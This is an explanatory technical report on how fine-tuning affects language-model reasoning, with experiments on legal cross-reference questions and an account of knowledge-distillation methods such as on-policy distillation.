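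Li and colleagues also tested whether the earlier copies were useful, by sampling 64 answers to each problem in a 2024 mathematics competition from a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. When they spread the 64 attempts over all eight copies, the share of problems with at least one correct answer was more than 19 percentage points higher than when they used the final copy alone. The number of attempts was the same, so the earlier copies solved problems that the final one rarely could, which is a good reason to keep them. But the earlier copies have different weights, so their success does not show that the ability remains anywhere in the final model.

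The experiments with the students' own chat answers give the strongest evidence on whether fine-tuning erases long reasoning. If a model can solve olympiad problems again after training on a few answers about everyday matters, it can't have learned that ability from them. The damaged weights must still have contained most of what the ability requires. The evidence is weaker when the recovery data include mathematics, because the model may be relearning some of the ability.

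A quick recovery may still be incomplete. With 200 problems, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a model that appears fully recovered could still be a few points worse. The same average could also come from a different set of solved problems, as Harmon and colleagues showed. Drawing up to 64 answers per olympiad problem from a damaged Qwen3-30B narrowed its gap to the undamaged model but did not close it. Further training with reinforcement learning helped some students and not others.

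Recovery after training on chat answers also does not prove that a specialised model can recover without losing its speciality. Those students had learned little that anyone needed to keep, so it did not matter if the recovery undid the earlier training. A hospital would want its model to regain its mathematical ability and keep its medical knowledge, which is what on-policy distillation attempts. Heavier training may do more permanent harm, and these experiments do not show that the Qwen2.5-3B model that could solve only 2 of 164 programming problems after MedCalc would recover as easily.

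Before deciding how to repair a model damaged by fine-tuning, developers can run a test that takes little compute. They give the model problems it now fails, start each answer with a few lines from the original model, and let the fine-tuned model finish. If it succeeds much more often than a weaker model given the same lines, the ability is probably still there, and light retraining may be enough to restore it. If it doesn't, returning to the original weights and fine-tuning more gently is probably safer.

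## Questions that depend on chains of cross-references

Legislation often spreads one rule over several provisions, so answering a question can mean following a reference from one statute to another. In the most relevant experiment, models given further training on legal text got better at answering when they had both of the provisions they needed, but worse at recognising when one was missing. This problem is narrower than we might expect from the step-reliability calculation, which suggests that fine-tuning would do the most damage on such questions because one wrong step can make the answer wrong.

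### Is this floor windowless?

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents SearchFireSafety, a benchmark of questions about Korean fire-safety law. It includes an exchange with the National Fire Agency about "windowless" floors, where South Korean regulations require extra equipment such as sprinklers. Someone asked whether the area of a 1,015-square-metre second floor included the open corridor along its outer side or ended at the inner wall.

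Under Article 2 of the fire decree, a floor above ground is windowless if its openings add up to no more than 1/30 of its floor area. Openings count only if they meet certain requirements, such as being large enough for a circle 50 centimetres across to fit through. For the floor area, the decree refers to Article 119 of the Building Act's decree, which measures a floor to the centrelines of its walls, columns or similar partitions. The agency therefore told the petitioner to measure to the centrelines, not the inner wall surface.

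The choice can change the result. One-thirtieth of 1,015 square metres is 33.8. If measuring to the inner wall gave only 900 square metres, the limit would be 30. A floor with 32 square metres of openings would then be windowless by the first measurement but not by the second.

This chain has two hops, counting the step from the question to Article 2. To follow it, a model first has to identify the pointer. "Floor area" looks like an ordinary phrase, so a model could easily skip the brackets and use the everyday meaning. It also has to select the pointers that matter. Article 119 opens with a reference to Article 84 of the Building Act, but that reference only gives the legal authority for the rule, so the answer doesn't need it.

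The next skill is finding the passage, which in most systems a separate search program does. Similar wording is a poor guide, because a question about corridors and fire safety shares few words with a definition in building law. On 876 real questions to the agency, the better of two neural search programs found 53.8% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. Chae and colleagues then moved up provisions that the top results cite, which raised this to 54.7% and helped the weaker program more, from 48.7% to 53.3%. These gains may be modest because the average question has only 1.5 relevant provisions, so many questions involve no chain.

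The model then has to apply the definition in the 1/30 calculation, which takes more than repeating it. Finally, if Article 119 is missing from the material, the model has to stop and report that it is missing. Fine-tuning could improve one of these skills and damage another.

### With both provisions and with only one

To test the last two skills, Chae and colleagues collected 4,467 provisions from 131 statutes and regulations and mapped the citations between them. GPT-4o then wrote multiple-choice questions about pairs of linked provisions. The researchers removed 1,076 questions that a model could answer from the first provision alone and 58 that it could not answer even with both. After format checks, 3,395 questions remained.

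Each model answered every question with neither provision, with both provisions, and with only the first. Every question included the option that the information was insufficient, which was correct when the model had only the first provision.

| Model | Correct with no provisions | Correct with both | Declined with both (wrong) | Declined with only the first (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 58.4% | 81.7% | 8.1% | 52.3% |
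| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1% | 84.5% | 5.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 79.5% | 5.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5% | 86.1% | 4.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 85.2% | 13.4% | 72.1% |

Qwen3-8B answered 79.5% of the questions correctly when given both provisions, but declined to answer only 51.3% of the time when it should have. It handled both versions correctly for between 31% and 51% of the questions, depending on how much the two sets of successes overlap. A law firm that tested it only with complete evidence would think it much more reliable than it is.

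GPT-4o was more cautious in general, since it also declined 13.4% of the questions it had enough information to answer. But it still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions best. Removing the second provision raised the share it declined by 59 percentage points, compared with 46 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions.

The models also did surprisingly well with no provisions at all. They must have remembered the law or picked the most plausible option, so part of the score with both provisions doesn't come from following the reference. In the third condition, a model that remembers Article 119 can choose the right definition without seeing it, and the benchmark marks that as wrong. This is reasonable, because the models were told to use only the supplied text, and a user can't tell a remembered rule from an invented one. Remembered rules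 can also be out of date. Korea reorganised its fire codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that models often give the old standards.

Multiple choice probably makes the task look easier than it is. When the models were given the right provisions and had to write their own answers to the agency's real questions, GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 18.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 59.0% of its own. The judge was somewhat stricter than human raters, accepting 62% of GPT-4o's answers in a check where they accepted 72%. That difference is too small to explain the gap between 18% and 79.5%.

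### Less caution after legal training

Chae and colleagues then gave Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B continued pretraining on legal text. Both models became more accurate when given no provisions and when given both provisions. But when the second provision was missing, they declined to answer less often.

This is evidence that the model became less cautious, not that it became worse at two-step reasoning in general. The training text is a likely cause. Statutes set out rules but almost never mention that the reader lacks the information to apply one, so next-token training on them rewards a model for completing the rule.

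Two other explanations could account for part of the drop. The models may have learned some of the withheld provisions during training, in which case some of their unsupported answers were correct. They may also have become worse at following the instruction to decline. Thede and colleagues found that legal fine-tuning weakened instruction following in Llama. Counting how many unsupported answers matched the missing provision would help separate these explanations.

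Legal training can also make models more cautious. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, Gemma attempted far fewer tasks with missing information after supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of legal and general examples. The kind of training data may therefore determine whether a model becomes more or less cautious.

The continued pretraining used LoRA. The correction had rank 256 and covered all the linear layers in the 8B model, but had rank 16 and covered only the attention mechanism's query and value matrices in the 32B model. For both models, the researchers also trained the output layer and the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. The peak learning rate was $10^{-5}$, and a strong weight decay pulled the corrections towards zero to limit forgetting. Caution still fell in both models despite their very different LoRA settings, so the effect does not seem to depend on one particular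 set-up. Full fine-tuning might have a larger effect, but the researchers did not test it in this experiment.

*Omanic* (2026) offers a possible parallel outside law. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic multi-hop questions improved Qwen3-8B's performance and concentrated its probability on fewer answers. This concentration helps when the evidence is complete and the model is usually right. If it carries over to questions with a missing link, the model will be overconfident.

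### Using the law in the prompt

Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning on legal questions teaches a model to use the provisions it receives. They trained LoRA adapters for six small models, using three random seeds per model, on questions about Bangladeshi law paired with the section that governs the answer. They then tested the models on 150 new questions in Bangla and English. The prompt contained either no law or five sections of the same act, including the governing one.

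A model can get better at legal questions without relying more on the supplied law. The researchers therefore measured how much the law helped before and after training, and took the difference:

$$(A_{\text{after}}^{\text{law}} - A_{\text{after}}^{\text{none}}) - (A_{\text{before}}^{\text{law}} - A_{\text{before}}^{\text{none}})$$

Here $A$ is accuracy. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in all four orderings, which random guessing achieves 0.4% of the time.

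| Model | No law, before → after | With the law, before → after | Change in benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7% → 44.9% | 27.3% → 41.8% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38.7% → 52.0% | 57.3% → 71.8% | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% → 53.8% | 68.0% → 70.2% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 57.3% → 60.0% | 76.7% → 78.4% | −0.9 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 70.0% → 58.9% | 84.7% → 78.7% | +5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.7% → 69.1% | 94.0% → 91.1% | +4.7 |

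Before training, five of the six models already used the law well. Fine-tuning produced no detectable increase in the law's benefit, as every confidence interval in the last column includes zero, though with 150 questions the test could have missed a gain of a few points. The two largest estimated increases would not be encouraging even if they were real. Gemma's benefit rose by 5.1 points because its accuracy fell by 11.1 points without the law and by only 6.0 with it. The two strongest models lost accuracy, while the two weakest gained more than 13 points both with and without the law.

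The training may have been too easy to teach this skill. To save memory, Mahadi and colleagues trained the models with the governing section alone, so the models never practised picking it out from among others. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the governing section with an irrelevant one in the test, but the models had to choose one of four answers and couldn't decline, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning changed their caution.

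The study also shows how easily a scoring method can create a gain. On questions from the Bangladeshi bar examination, one version of Qwen3.5-2B improved by 50 points when the scoring program accepted only an exact answer line, which the original model wrote 5.8% of the time. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters, the gain was 3 points.

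### Learning from a teacher that quotes the law

In the Bangladeshi study, the model learned mostly from answers. Distillation can also train a model on the teacher's reasoning from the statute to the answer. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with 550 billion parameters answer questions about Canadian federal law, writing out its reasoning and quoting the provisions it used. In one example, about an embassy buying a house for visiting diplomats, the reasoning combines the definition of a non-Canadian, a ban on purchases by non-Canadians and an exception for diplomatic use.

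A program discarded examples whose quotes did not match the act. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA on 1,530 of the remaining examples, with the act's text in every prompt. They tested this off-policy student on 195 questions about other acts, with and without the relevant act's text in the prompt.

| Measure | Original, with the act | Student, with the act | Original, without | Student, without |
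|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the teacher's cited sections that the model also cited | 57.9% | 78.1% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Number of quotes | 57 | 344 | 184 | 273 |
| Share of quotes not traceable to the act | 21.1% | 19.5% | 96.7% | 83.2% |

With the act available, the student cited many more of the relevant sections than the original model. It also quoted six times as often with about the same accuracy, so it produced roughly 67 unsupported quotes, compared with the original model's 12. Without the act, the student kept quoting in fluent legal prose, and about five out of six quotes were unsupported. Distillation had not taught it to stop quoting when the source was missing, though the original model's quotes were even less reliable.

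Xu and colleagues included 334 examples in their dataset that leave out a fact needed for the answer. The teacher had to label each question as answerable or not, but the student's training text contained only the reasoning and the answer. Xu and colleagues do not report how well the student recognised the incomplete cases. Long chains of cross-references are probably rare in the data, because the pipeline split large acts into parts and allowed the model writing the questions to skip text that depended too heavily on other material.

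A separate model can be trained to detect missing links. *StepGap* (2026) used 1,000 labelled reasoning steps to distil a checker for missing evidence into a model with 7 billion weights. The student scored 0.63 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed gaps and false alarms, against 0.72 for the teacher. But the teacher itself agreed only weakly with human labels, scoring 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.70.

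How the teacher's reasoning is divided up also matters. *STEPER* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) distilled Llama 3.1 70B into the 8B version for questions that need several rounds of search. Ordinary distillation showed the student the complete reasoning along with all the passages. At the first step of a real search, when it had only a few passages, the student often tried to write the whole chain at once. *STEPER* therefore used separate training examples for the early, middle and final steps, each with only the passages found so far. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 53.7% with this method and 49.0% with ordinary distillation. Training on partial evidence may make a student less likely to invent the next link, but the study did not test questions whose missing passage is never found.

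### Chains recalled from the weights

The models in all these legal experiments could read at least some of the law in their prompts. It is harder for a model to recall every link from its weights. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography gave facts such as a birthday and an employer, and named one friend and one enemy. A one-hop question might ask for someone's birthday, and a two-hop question for the birthday of that person's friend. The models had to answer immediately, without writing down the friend's name first.

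The researchers fine-tuned a model on one-hop and two-hop questions about people from one half of the population. The other half appeared only in pretraining.

| Method | People | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trained half | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Full fine-tuning | Held-out half | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| LoRA | Trained half | 100% | 8% | 1% |
| LoRA | Held-out half | 93% | 1% | 1% |

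After full fine-tuning, the model could answer two-hop questions about people in the trained half, but its three-hop accuracy stayed at 1%. It had probably memorised links between particular people and answers, because a general method for combining facts should have helped at least a little with a third hop. The model also lost access to simple facts about the other 50,000 people. With LoRA, it kept most of those facts but barely learned to answer two-hop questions. The paper gives a learning rate only for LoRA, so it is unclear whether the model would have forgotten less under full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate.

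With LoRA training on one-hop questions alone, the model recalled 97% of the held-out facts but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions. If it had combined the facts reliably, it should have answered about 94%, so accumulated recall errors don't explain the failure.

Karmim and colleagues added statements such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" to the pretraining data for half the population. Accuracy on two-hop questions left out of fine-tuning then rose to as much as 76% for that half, but stayed at about 1% for everyone else. The models were tiny and the facts artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to a modern model that reasons in writing. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a model trained on a body of law can, without writing out its reasoning, connect provisions it has only seen separately.

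Results from larger models also favour putting the text in the prompt over continued pretraining. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested Mistral-7B on four-option questions about 2024 events that occurred after its training data ended. It initially scored 27.6%, compared with 32.0% after continued pretraining on articles about the events and 65.4% when a search program supplied relevant text instead. Supervised fine-tuning on similar questions scored highest, at 81.3%, though the model may have learned facts or clues from those questions.

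However, the test of continued pretraining may not have been fair. It used LoRA with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is low for that method. Yang and colleagues also report dividing the articles into pieces of 1,000 tokens and then cutting training sequences to 300. If they applied that limit to the articles, they left more than half of the text out of training.

### A test that would compare the methods hop by hop

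A search found no study that directly compares full fine-tuning with distillation by number of hops. Karmim and colleagues list distillation among the methods they did not test. The distillation studies in law and multi-step search do not include a matching run of full fine-tuning on answers alone.

In a fair comparison, every version would start from the same model and train on the same questions. If the student were smaller, it would be hard to tell whether a weak result came from distillation or from the student's size.

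| Version | What it learns to write | Which weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing new | None |
| Fully fine-tuned | The correct answer | All, at an ordinary learning rate |
| Gently tuned | The correct answer | All, at a low learning rate |
| Distilled | A teacher's reasoning and answer | All, at each of the two rates |

Researchers need to train the distilled version at both learning rates because training every weight on a teacher's text is also full fine-tuning. If they compared a model distilled at the low rate with one fine-tuned at the high rate, they could not tell whether the teacher or the learning rate made the difference.

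The questions would require chains of one to five provisions. *KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Korean law, is a useful model, with 55 one-hop, 125 two-hop and 46 three-hop questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could answer a question from only some of its provisions, and legal experts then reviewed the questions that passed. For a five-hop question, removing each provision in turn would take five checks.

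Each version of the model would receive the same passages, with irrelevant provisions added so that every prompt had about the same length. Without that padding, longer chains would also mean longer prompts, and Sinha and colleagues found that length alone can lower accuracy. The researchers should also change some of the rules, for example by replacing 1/30 with 1/25, so that a model answering from memory gets the question wrong. Training on chains of up to three provisions, from different statutes, and testing on chains of four and five would show whether the skill extends to longer chains.

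In the missing-link condition, another provision from the same act would replace one link in the chain. The model would have to decline to answer and name the provision it needs. Scoring this version together with the complete version of the same question would prevent a model from doing well by always declining or always answering.

The pattern of scores would show what kind of damage fine-tuning had done. If it lowered reliability from 98% to 95% per step, accuracy would fall from 98% to 95% on one-hop questions and from 90% to 77% on five-hop questions. A model that could no longer combine provisions would do well on one-hop questions but much worse on two-hop questions. A model that had become less cautious would score the same as before on complete chains and lower only on chains with a missing link.

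The test would need far more questions than KoBLEX has. At 77% accuracy, 46 questions give a margin of error of about 12 points either way, nearly as large as the five-hop effect in this example. With 1,000 questions for each number of hops, the margin would be under 3 points.

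## How a teacher model trains a student

A teacher can provide a student's training targets in three forms, and the choice often depends on how much access the trainer has to the teacher.

| What the teacher provides | Who writes the training text | Access the trainer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every possible next token | Anyone | The teacher's full predictions, over the student's vocabulary |
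| Whole answers | The teacher | The ability to send it prompts |
| A grade for each token | The student | The teacher's probabilities for text it did not write |

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. Hinton's team trained small networks to reproduce all of a large network's probabilities, including those for wrong answers.

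Suppose a patient leaflet begins "Take this tablet with", and the next word is "food". SFT rewards the student for predicting "food" but gives it no information about whether "water" or "milk" would have been a reasonable guess. A teacher's prediction does. Say the teacher gives the three words scores of 4, 2 and 0. A model turns the score $z_v$ of each word $v$ into a probability with the softmax function:

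$$P^{(T)}(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even:

| Temperature | "food" | "water" | "milk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The student learns from the smaller probabilities that "water" is a plausible alternative and "milk" a less likely one. At temperature 1, these two words together have only 13% of the probability, so they have little influence on the loss. Raising the temperature to 2 increases their share to 33%. The student uses the same temperature during training and returns to 1 afterwards, so if it matched the softened probabilities exactly, it would also match the original ones.

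With $Q$ for the student's probabilities, the loss at one position is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -T^2\sum_v P^{(T)}(v)\,\log Q^{(T)}(v)$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for weaker gradients at high temperatures. If an untrained student scores all three words equally, the gradient on its score for "food" is −0.53 at temperature 1 but would be only −0.17 at temperature 2 without the factor. Multiplying by 4 brings it to −0.66. Hinton and colleagues usually added an ordinary loss on the correct answer, with a smaller weight, and the factor keeps the balance between the two losses about the same when the temperature changes.

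Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much a student can learn from the small probabilities. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they adjusted a single number that had made it predict "3" too rarely. They chose that number using the test images, which inflates the second figure, but the student could not have learned the shape of a 3 from that adjustment. It must have learned it from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

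High temperatures seem less useful for language. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 on machine translation and found that 1 worked best. This may be because several next words are often reasonable, so the probabilities are already fairly even.

Matching the teacher's full predictions can also take a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would require storing a trillion probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large Chinese open model, avoids this by storing the teacher's last internal state at each position and recomputing the probabilities from it when needed.

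### Learning from text the teacher wrote

Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole translations, not just for single words. The number of possible translations is far too large for that, so they had the teacher translate each training sentence, kept the most probable translation that a search could find, and trained the student on it. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, the loss is

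$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log Q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the SFT loss computed on answers the teacher generated. A single translation captures little of the teacher's output distribution, averaging only 1.3% of its probability in the German–English experiments. Even so, students trained this way translated from English into German better than students trained to match the teacher word by word, and did about as well on Thai.

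If the teacher instead draws each word at random according to its own probabilities, training on enough of its text has the same average effect as matching its full predictions on that text. Sampling is less efficient, because the student would see "milk" only about once in 63 samples. Trainers often discard answers with a wrong final result, so the student learns from the teacher's successes rather than its typical behaviour, which is usually what people want.

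This method's main advantage is that the trainer needs only the teacher's answers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes it as the dominant way to distil reasoning, because companies often withhold their models' scores and models from different families split text into tokens differently. But trainers who can get a teacher's answers do not always have permission to train on them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats collecting answers for training as a threat to model providers and proposes a defence.

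Different tokenisers are a problem even when both models are open. Suppose the teacher treats "tenancy" as one token, while the student writes "ten" and then "ancy". The student's probability for "ten" also covers "tenant", "tent" and "tennis", so it isn't directly comparable to the teacher's probability for "tenancy". As Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, lining up the places where the two models' tokens end does not fully solve this. There are methods for converting between the two sets of probabilities, including one in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026), but it is simpler to choose a teacher and student from the same family.

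### When the student cannot copy everything

A small student can't match its teacher perfectly on every prompt, so the direction of the KL divergence affects which mistakes the student makes. If $P$ is the teacher's distribution and $Q$ is the student's, forward KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ and reverse KL is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$.

Suppose a contract requires a tenant to pay for repairs, and the teacher has to continue "The tenant". It gives "must" and "shall" 0.49 each, and "may", which would turn the duty into a choice, 0.02. Imagine that the student can manage only one of two imperfect predictions:

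| Student | "must" | "may" | "shall" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Peaked | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the uniform student. It weights each word by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises the peaked student for giving "shall" almost no probability. Reverse KL is lower for the peaked student because it weights each word by the student's own probability. It penalises the uniform student for giving "may" far too much probability, but adds little penalty for the peaked student's low probability on "shall".

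For this contract, the peaked student is clearly better, because the uniform one would get the tenant's duty wrong a third of the time. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argues for using reverse KL with small students mainly because, under forward KL, a student that can't represent all the teacher's good answers may spread its probability over bad ones in between.

The same behaviour could be dangerous if the words were two diagnoses to which the teacher gave equal probability. The peaked student would give one a probability of 96% and almost never mention the other. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that the best direction depended on the task, and that moving from forward towards reverse KL made a student's summaries less varied. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026)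 notes that recent work increasingly favours reverse KL because it performs better, but that a student can reach a low reverse KL while matching the teacher's less likely alternatives poorly. For medical uses, it would be sensible to test whether the student's confidence is justified as well as whether its top answer is right.

### Grading the student's own answers

Because of teacher forcing, a student that learns only from teacher text meets its own errors for the first time in use.

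Suppose a student has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step, and then gets every later step wrong because it was never trained to recover. It will average up to 2.1 wrong steps in a 20-step solution and up to 8.2 in a 40-step solution, about four times as many. If it recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4. In 2011, Stéphane Ross and colleagues proved a general version of this for systems that imitate an expert, showing that in the worst case total error grows with the square of the length. Their remedy was to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

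On-policy distillation applies this remedy to language models. An example is the earlier question about windowless floors, in which a floor of 1,015 square metres was windowless because its 32 square metres of openings fell below the limit of 33.8 square metres, 1/30 of the floor's area.

The student first writes its own answer. It says that one-thirtieth of 1,015 is 30.8, and concludes that the floor is not windowless. The teacher then reads the question and this answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and gives a probability to each token in view of everything before it. The grade for the token $y_t$ is

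$$A_t = \log P(y_t \mid c_t) - \log Q(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $c_t$ stands for the question and the answer so far. With invented probabilities, and treating the number as one token, three of the grades might be:

| Token in the student's answer | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", before the number | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| "30.8" | 0.60 | 0.01 | −4.09 |
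| "not", before "windowless" | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Finally, the training program updates the student's weights, making tokens with positive grades more likely and tokens with negative grades less likely:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The grades stay fixed during this step. The updated student then writes new answers, and the process repeats. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two distillation stages for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super. In the first, the student answered 512 prompts in each of 30 rounds, or about 15,000 answers in all.

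This procedure reduces reverse KL. If we average the grade over all the tokens that the student might have written at a position, the result is minus the reverse KL there. For the peaked student in the contract example, the average is −0.58. The corresponding loss for whole answers is

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\right]$$

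where $y\sim Q$ means that the student writes the answers. On-policy training can also use forward KL, as Agarwal and colleagues often did, because the choice of who writes the text is separate from the choice of direction.

In the example, nearly all the correction falls on the incorrect number. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer would show that the answer was wrong, but not where the error occurred. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares these methods to ways of learning chess. Learning only from wins and losses is like playing without a coach, and learning from teacher text is like watching a grandmaster reach positions a beginner never will. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of the beginner's own moves.

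A closed model that returns only text can't grade tokens this way. It can still judge whole answers, for instance against a list of criteria for each prompt, and Song and Zheng describe several such methods. However, a single score for an answer gives the student much less detail than grades for each token.

### Where grading fails

A low grade for "30.8" doesn't show the student that it should write "33.8". Song and Zheng explain that lowering one token's score shifts probability mostly towards the alternatives the student already favours. If "34.8" was the student's next most likely number, it might write that next time. Comparing the two models' full predictions solves this problem by showing which number the teacher prefers.

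Developers disagree about whether full predictions are worth the extra work. The *DeepSeek-V4* team used them because it found that grading only the chosen tokens gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. In preliminary experiments for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's team found that full predictions did not improve the results and did consistently worse on some tool-use tasks. The team suspects that a teacher's full predictions become unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. The two teams used different teachers and students, so neither result shows which method is better in general. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Liang, Qu and colleagues compromise by comparing the teacher's 32 most likely tokens individually and combining all the others into one group.

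The teacher's scores can also become less reliable as the student makes mistakes. In the example, the teacher barely penalizes "not windowless", because that conclusion follows from the incorrect limit. Song and Zheng cite evidence that teachers become less accurate at continuing a student's mathematical solution as the student's part gets longer. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. To prevent this, they sampled each training token from a mixture of the two models' probabilities, with 20% weight on the teacher's.

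Grading also works poorly when the student almost never produces a good attempt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that training closed 86% of the gap between the student and its specialised teacher on GDPval, a test of workplace tasks, but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the exam teacher having learned from a large amount of text that the student had never seen. With brief SFT on the teacher's kind of data before grading, the final GDPval score was 46.7, compared with 35.3 without it, but the exam score hardly improved.

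When a specialised field requires facts the student has never learned, such as a drug's dosing rules, the student should probably learn them from text first, because grades on its guesses will rarely lead it to the right ones. Grading seems better suited to helping the student use what it already partly knows.

### From two papers to standard practice

Two papers from June 2023 established on-policy distillation of language models. Gu and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, introduced MiniLLM. Agarwal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, introduced generalized knowledge distillation, which lets the trainer choose what share of the training text the student writes and how to measure the distance between the two models. Both groups reported better small students than earlier methods produced.

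Generalized knowledge distillation compares the student and teacher at each position separately, while MiniLLM also penalizes a token for the later disagreements it leads to. This is closer to the real goal, but summing those disagreements adds noise and initially favoured very short answers, including empty ones, so Gu and colleagues had to correct for length.

In 2026, leading developers commonly use on-policy distillation to combine specialists. They train several copies of a model for different fields, such as mathematics, programming and conversation, then use them as teachers for one student. *DeepSeek-V4* describes more than ten such teachers, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) seven. Usually, only the specialist in a prompt's field grades the student's response. The method is no longer limited to large laboratories, since public tools such as Hugging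 Face's TRL library support it (*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

### Three arrangements with the same name

These training signals do not determine which model is the teacher, so a hospital that wants to "use distillation" could mean any of three arrangements, each with different benefits and risks.

The hospital could have a large general model teach a small student model about medicine. The student would be cheaper to run, and the hospital would not have to fine-tune the large model. The teacher keeps its general ability because its weights never change. However, it can teach only medicine that it has already learned or that is in its prompt. The Canadian legal study put the statute in the teacher's prompt.

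Alternatively, the hospital could fine-tune the large model on medical records and then have it teach a small student. Gu and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both used teachers that had already been fine-tuned for the task. This gives the student a more knowledgeable teacher, but the teacher may also pass on problems caused by fine-tuning. If medical fine-tuning has taught it to skip its reasoning or ignore formatting instructions, a student that matches it closely will learn the same habits. The student learns only from the teacher's behaviour on the training prompts, so medical questions would not directly pass on a loss of programming ability. Programming questions would, so if the hospital added some to protect the student's general ability, the original model would be a better teacher for them.

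Finally, a model can teach itself. In one version, the teacher is a frozen earlier copy that grades the student on general prompts. The Nemotron 3.5 team sent 5% of its first-stage prompts to such a copy, which gives no correction until the student starts to drift from it. In another, the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a worked solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) compares several amounts of help, from a full solution to only the type of problem. Its prompts tell the teacher to understand the help without copying it and then solve the problem in its own words.

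Self-teaching with extra information needs particular care in law. If the teacher can see a provision that the student cannot, its grades will reward the student for stating a rule it was not shown. This could teach the student the rule, but it could also teach it to make up provisions when they are missing, a weakness that continued pretraining made worse in the Korean study. Giving both copies the same statutes and showing only the teacher the worked reasoning would avoid this.

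Combining specialists, like self-teaching, usually makes the model no cheaper to run, because the student is as large as its teachers.

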